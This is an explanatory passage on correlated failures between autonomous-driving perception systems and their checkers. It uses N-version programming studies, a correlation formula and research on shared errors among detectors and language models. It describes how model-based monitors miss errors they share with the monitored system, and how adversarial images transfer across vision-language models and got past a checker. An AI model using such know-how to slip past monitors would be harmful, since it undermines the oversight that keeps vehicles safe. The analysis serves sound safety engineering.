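In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA study's count of identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that experiment, and its results also contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. According to the abstract of the paper on that experiment, *An experimental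 evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the degree of independence determines how much redundancy helps.

A small student project can't settle how well the method works elsewhere, as the critics said, but Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this problem. Nobody in the dispute produced data in which independence held.

A rerun with AI programmers had a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.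 Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

### What correlation does to the detection rate

A short formula shows how much shared failure costs. Suppose the perception system's object detector is wrong on a share *p* of frames. The checker gives the wrong verdict on a share *c*, either by accepting a wrong report or by rejecting a correct one. Both fail on a share

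*J* = *p* × *c* + ρ × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × *c*(1 − *c*)].

The term *p* × *c* is the rate at which both programs would fail on the same frame if their failures were independent. The correlation, ρ, is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same frames. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each program's record of successes and failures varies. Multiplying ρ by the square root converts the correlation into a share of frames.

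If the detector fails on 1% of frames and the checker on 5%, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05% of frames. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures adds 0.3 times the product of their standard deviations (2.17%), or 0.65 percentage points, for a total of 0.70%. The checker then misses about 70% of the detector's errors.

The table applies the formula to 100,000 frames, of which the detector gets 1,000 wrong. The checker is 95% accurate in every row.

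| Correlation | Detector errors that pass | Detection rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95% | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 158 | 84% | 4,842 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 267 | 73% | 4,733 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 484 | 52% | 4,516 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 701 | 30% | 4,299 | 7% |
| 0.44 (the maximum here) | 1,000 | 0% | 4,000 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be weak in most fields, means that the checker misses five times as many of the detector's errors as it would if their failures were independent. The maximum possible correlation is well below 1 because the checker fails five times as often as the detector, so most of its failures must occur on frames that the detector got right.

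Two programs can have correlated failures without sharing any code or data. Ron and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee, which showed that programs developed separately may not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10% of frames are hard, perhaps because it is dark and raining. The detector fails on 9.1% of these and 0.1% of the rest, and the checker fails on 41% and 1%. Their overall failure rates are still 1% and 5%. Even if their failures are independent within each group of frames, the checker misses 37% of the detector's errors, and the overall correlation between their failures is about 0.15.

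### Shared sensors

A checker and a perception system may both fail on the same difficult scenes. They may also share a sensor, training data, a base model or habits of description, and one input may mislead them both.

A shared sensor is the easiest cause of joint failure to recognise. For instance, the rules that infer a red light from other drivers' behaviour depend on the same car's cameras to locate those drivers. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), simulated ice and condensation severely affected every object detector tested, so a second detector behind the same lens would have helped little. Most detectors tolerated scratches and dirt fairly well.

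Shared dependencies can also be less obvious. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (2019) describes a monitor that obtains one safety-related distance in five ways and compares the results. Three of the five depend on the lidar, so a single lidar error can make most of the results wrong.

Adding a second camera may help less than adding a different detector. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much several detectors' errors overlap in the CARLA driving simulator. One small detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections. The table shows the effect of adding a second camera or a second detector. The last column is an estimate from their figures.

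| Added to YOLOv8n | Objects both got wrong | Share of YOLOv8n's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Same detector, camera 30 cm to the left | 15.5% | 80% |
| YOLOv5n, an older relative | 15.6% | 80% |
| YOLOv11n, a newer relative | 14.5% | 75% |
| SSD, a different design | 15.3% | 79% |
| RT-DETR, a different design | 9.6% | 49% |
| FCOS, a different design | 7.8% | 40% |

The test was slightly biased against the second camera because it used the first camera's view to decide which objects were there. Using a detector with a different design doesn't guarantee independent errors either. SSD repeated as many of YOLOv8n's errors as the models related to YOLOv8n did, perhaps because it was the weakest of the main detectors and made more errors of every kind. Even FCOS repeated far more errors than we would expect if the two detectors' errors were independent.

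### Shared training and shared base models

If two programs learn from the same pictures, neither learns about anything the pictures leave out. For instance, projected road signs have fooled detectors, and a checker that learned from the same pictures as those detectors would probably accept the signs too. It is hard to measure how much shared training pictures contribute to shared errors, because developers often keep their training data private.

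There is better evidence on how much the errors of finished models overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This matters for a checker that compares two answers, because it raises an alarm when two wrong answers differ but not when they match.

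Agreement was higher between models from the same company. In a second set of 349 models, it was also higher between those with the same underlying architecture. When one of Meta's vision-language models, which is based on a text-only model, and a closely related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. If a carmaker built its driving software on Cosmos-Reason1, the semantic observer that uses the same model could make the same mistakes as the driving software.

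More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. This may be because the models' training data overlaps, or because good models get only the hardest questions wrong. In either case, switching to a more accurate checker may help less than expected, because its remaining errors are more likely to be ones the perception system also makes.

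Vision-language models also share many of their errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 of them on questions about pictures. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The models were wrong much more often than the 1% and 5% assumed in the worked example, where the correlation cannot exceed 0.44, so these figures can't be used there. If two models were each wrong on 20% of questions, these correlations would mean that one repeats about 74% of the other's errors when they are from the same family and 62% when they are from different families. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent ones.

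Adding more models therefore isn't a reliable fix. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong answer and outvote the models that were right.

### Shared habits of description

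Models also tend to describe what is usual instead of what is there. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls this "prior bias" and defines it as a plausible answer that follows statistical expectations regardless of the picture. A plausibility check would normally accept such an answer.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how much models' answers changed when parts of a picture were blurred. In the three pairs of models it examined closely, joint errors were most common on questions where the picture had little effect on either model's answer. Something similar might happen on the road at a quiet junction late at night. If the perception system and its checker both expect no pedestrian there, both may miss a real one.

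### Inputs that mislead both

An adversarial input made for one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), images altered to mislead one small model also led Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o to give wrong captions in about two-thirds of cases. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better.

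Attacks usually transfer less well between models that process images differently. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested altered images on several image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on the reference encoder and between 39% and 52% of the time on three others. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), attacks transferred best between models with the same encoder and succeeded at most 19.6% of the time on a model with a very different one. *ADVEDM* (2025), which studies attacks on robots and other machines controlled by vision-language models, also found that attacks were weaker but still notable against commercial models that the attacker couldn't inspect.

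So an attack designed to fool the perception system is probably less likely to fool a checker with a different encoder. This agrees with the finding that attacks on ordinary driving networks did little harm to vision-language models. But the protection is partial, and attackers who knew only the general design of the context-profile checker still got past it most of the time. Misleading text in a scene is another risk, because vision-language models may treat it as true, and two models that read the same text may make the same mistake.

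### Visual errors and extra reasoning

Checkers based on language models rely on reasoning to notice the perception system's errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this will work for perception errors. The study tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of which included a picture. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were involved in 16% of the failed cases. A car's perception system faces all of these difficulties.

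Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text in a test that required a model to answer four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on vision questions. More reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake because the model can work through the numbers again. But if the model has misperceived which lane a cyclist is in, further reasoning is likely to start from the same mistake.

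Different models also failed on the same questions. On one version of a spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed at least once, and 78 of the 108 attempts were wrong. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong attempts. A panel of models from different companies could easily have agreed on a wrong answer to the difficult version. Models also shared a habit of answering the familiar form of a question and overlooking a changed detail, which happened in 8% of wrong answers.

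These percentages don't apply directly to driving, because none of the results come from a car and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. A language model sorted the errors by cause, although a second model attributed almost the same share to perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in current models, using a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

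A reasoner should therefore be more useful when the report is accurate but misleading than when it is wrong, which fits the results of Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor. When the report is wrong, another measurement, such as whether a traffic light is getting closer, would probably help the reasoner more than extra time to think.

People may also be more independent checkers than another model would be. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did best on vision questions and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the reverse. A remote operator could act as this checker, but only when the car can wait for an answer.

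### Partial independence still helps

A second program can still help. Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for groups of three that voted, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for the groups would have been roughly 0.000001, so voting helped much less than the theory predicted. In the rerun by Ron and colleagues, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

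In the worked example, a checker with a correlation of 0.3 still catches about 300 of the detector's 1,000 errors. That checker could be worth having if its 4,300 false alarms prompt only a second look.

It is dangerous to justify a very low failure rate by assuming that the checker and the perception system fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the level of reliability that life-critical systems need. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, even showing that joint failures occur on fewer than one frame in a million would take about three million independent, correctly labelled frames with no joint failures.

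### Measuring a checker on real errors

The most useful measure of a checker's independence is its detection rate on the errors its own detector actually makes. A team could measure it as follows:

1. Run the detector on recorded drives with trusted labels and collect its errors, including missed objects.
2. Run the checker on those errors and on a random sample of the detector's correct reports.
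3. Calculate how often the checker is wrong on each group.

If the failures are independent, the checker will be wrong about equally often on the detector's errors and on its correct reports. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.3, it is wrong on 70% of the errors and 4.3% of the correct reports. In a similar test, Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor was wrong about twice as often on the errors as on the correct reports.

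The test needs a lot of driving. If a detector fails on 1% of frames, collecting 100 independent errors takes about 10,000 frames, and many more if neighbouring frames repeat the same error. If the checker catches 30 of those 100 errors, its true detection rate could be from about 22% to 40%. The result is also weak evidence of how the checker would perform against attackers, who can look for errors it is likely to miss.

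A checker's detection rate depends on the detector it checks, so *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures a monitor's safety gain for one particular perception function. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show how much the result can vary. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA and paired it with an emergency-braking monitor at five stages of training. The monitor involved no machine learning and used lidar, which the network did not.

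| Stage of training | Crashes per km, network alone | Crashes per km, with monitor | Crashes prevented in light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.60 | 0.154 | 76% |
| Fifth | 0.42 | 0.174 | 57% |

The monitor reduced crashes at every stage. But as the network learned to avoid the easier crashes, a larger share of the remaining ones were crashes the monitor couldn't prevent. Between the second and fifth stages, the network's crash rate fell by about 30% when it drove alone but rose by about 13% when it drove with the monitor. If the monitor had stayed as effective as it was at the second stage, the rate with the monitor at the fifth would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre instead of 0.174. The network was still a very poor driver, and the simulation didn't allow false alarms to cause crashes, so the study doesn't show how common this effect is in real cars.
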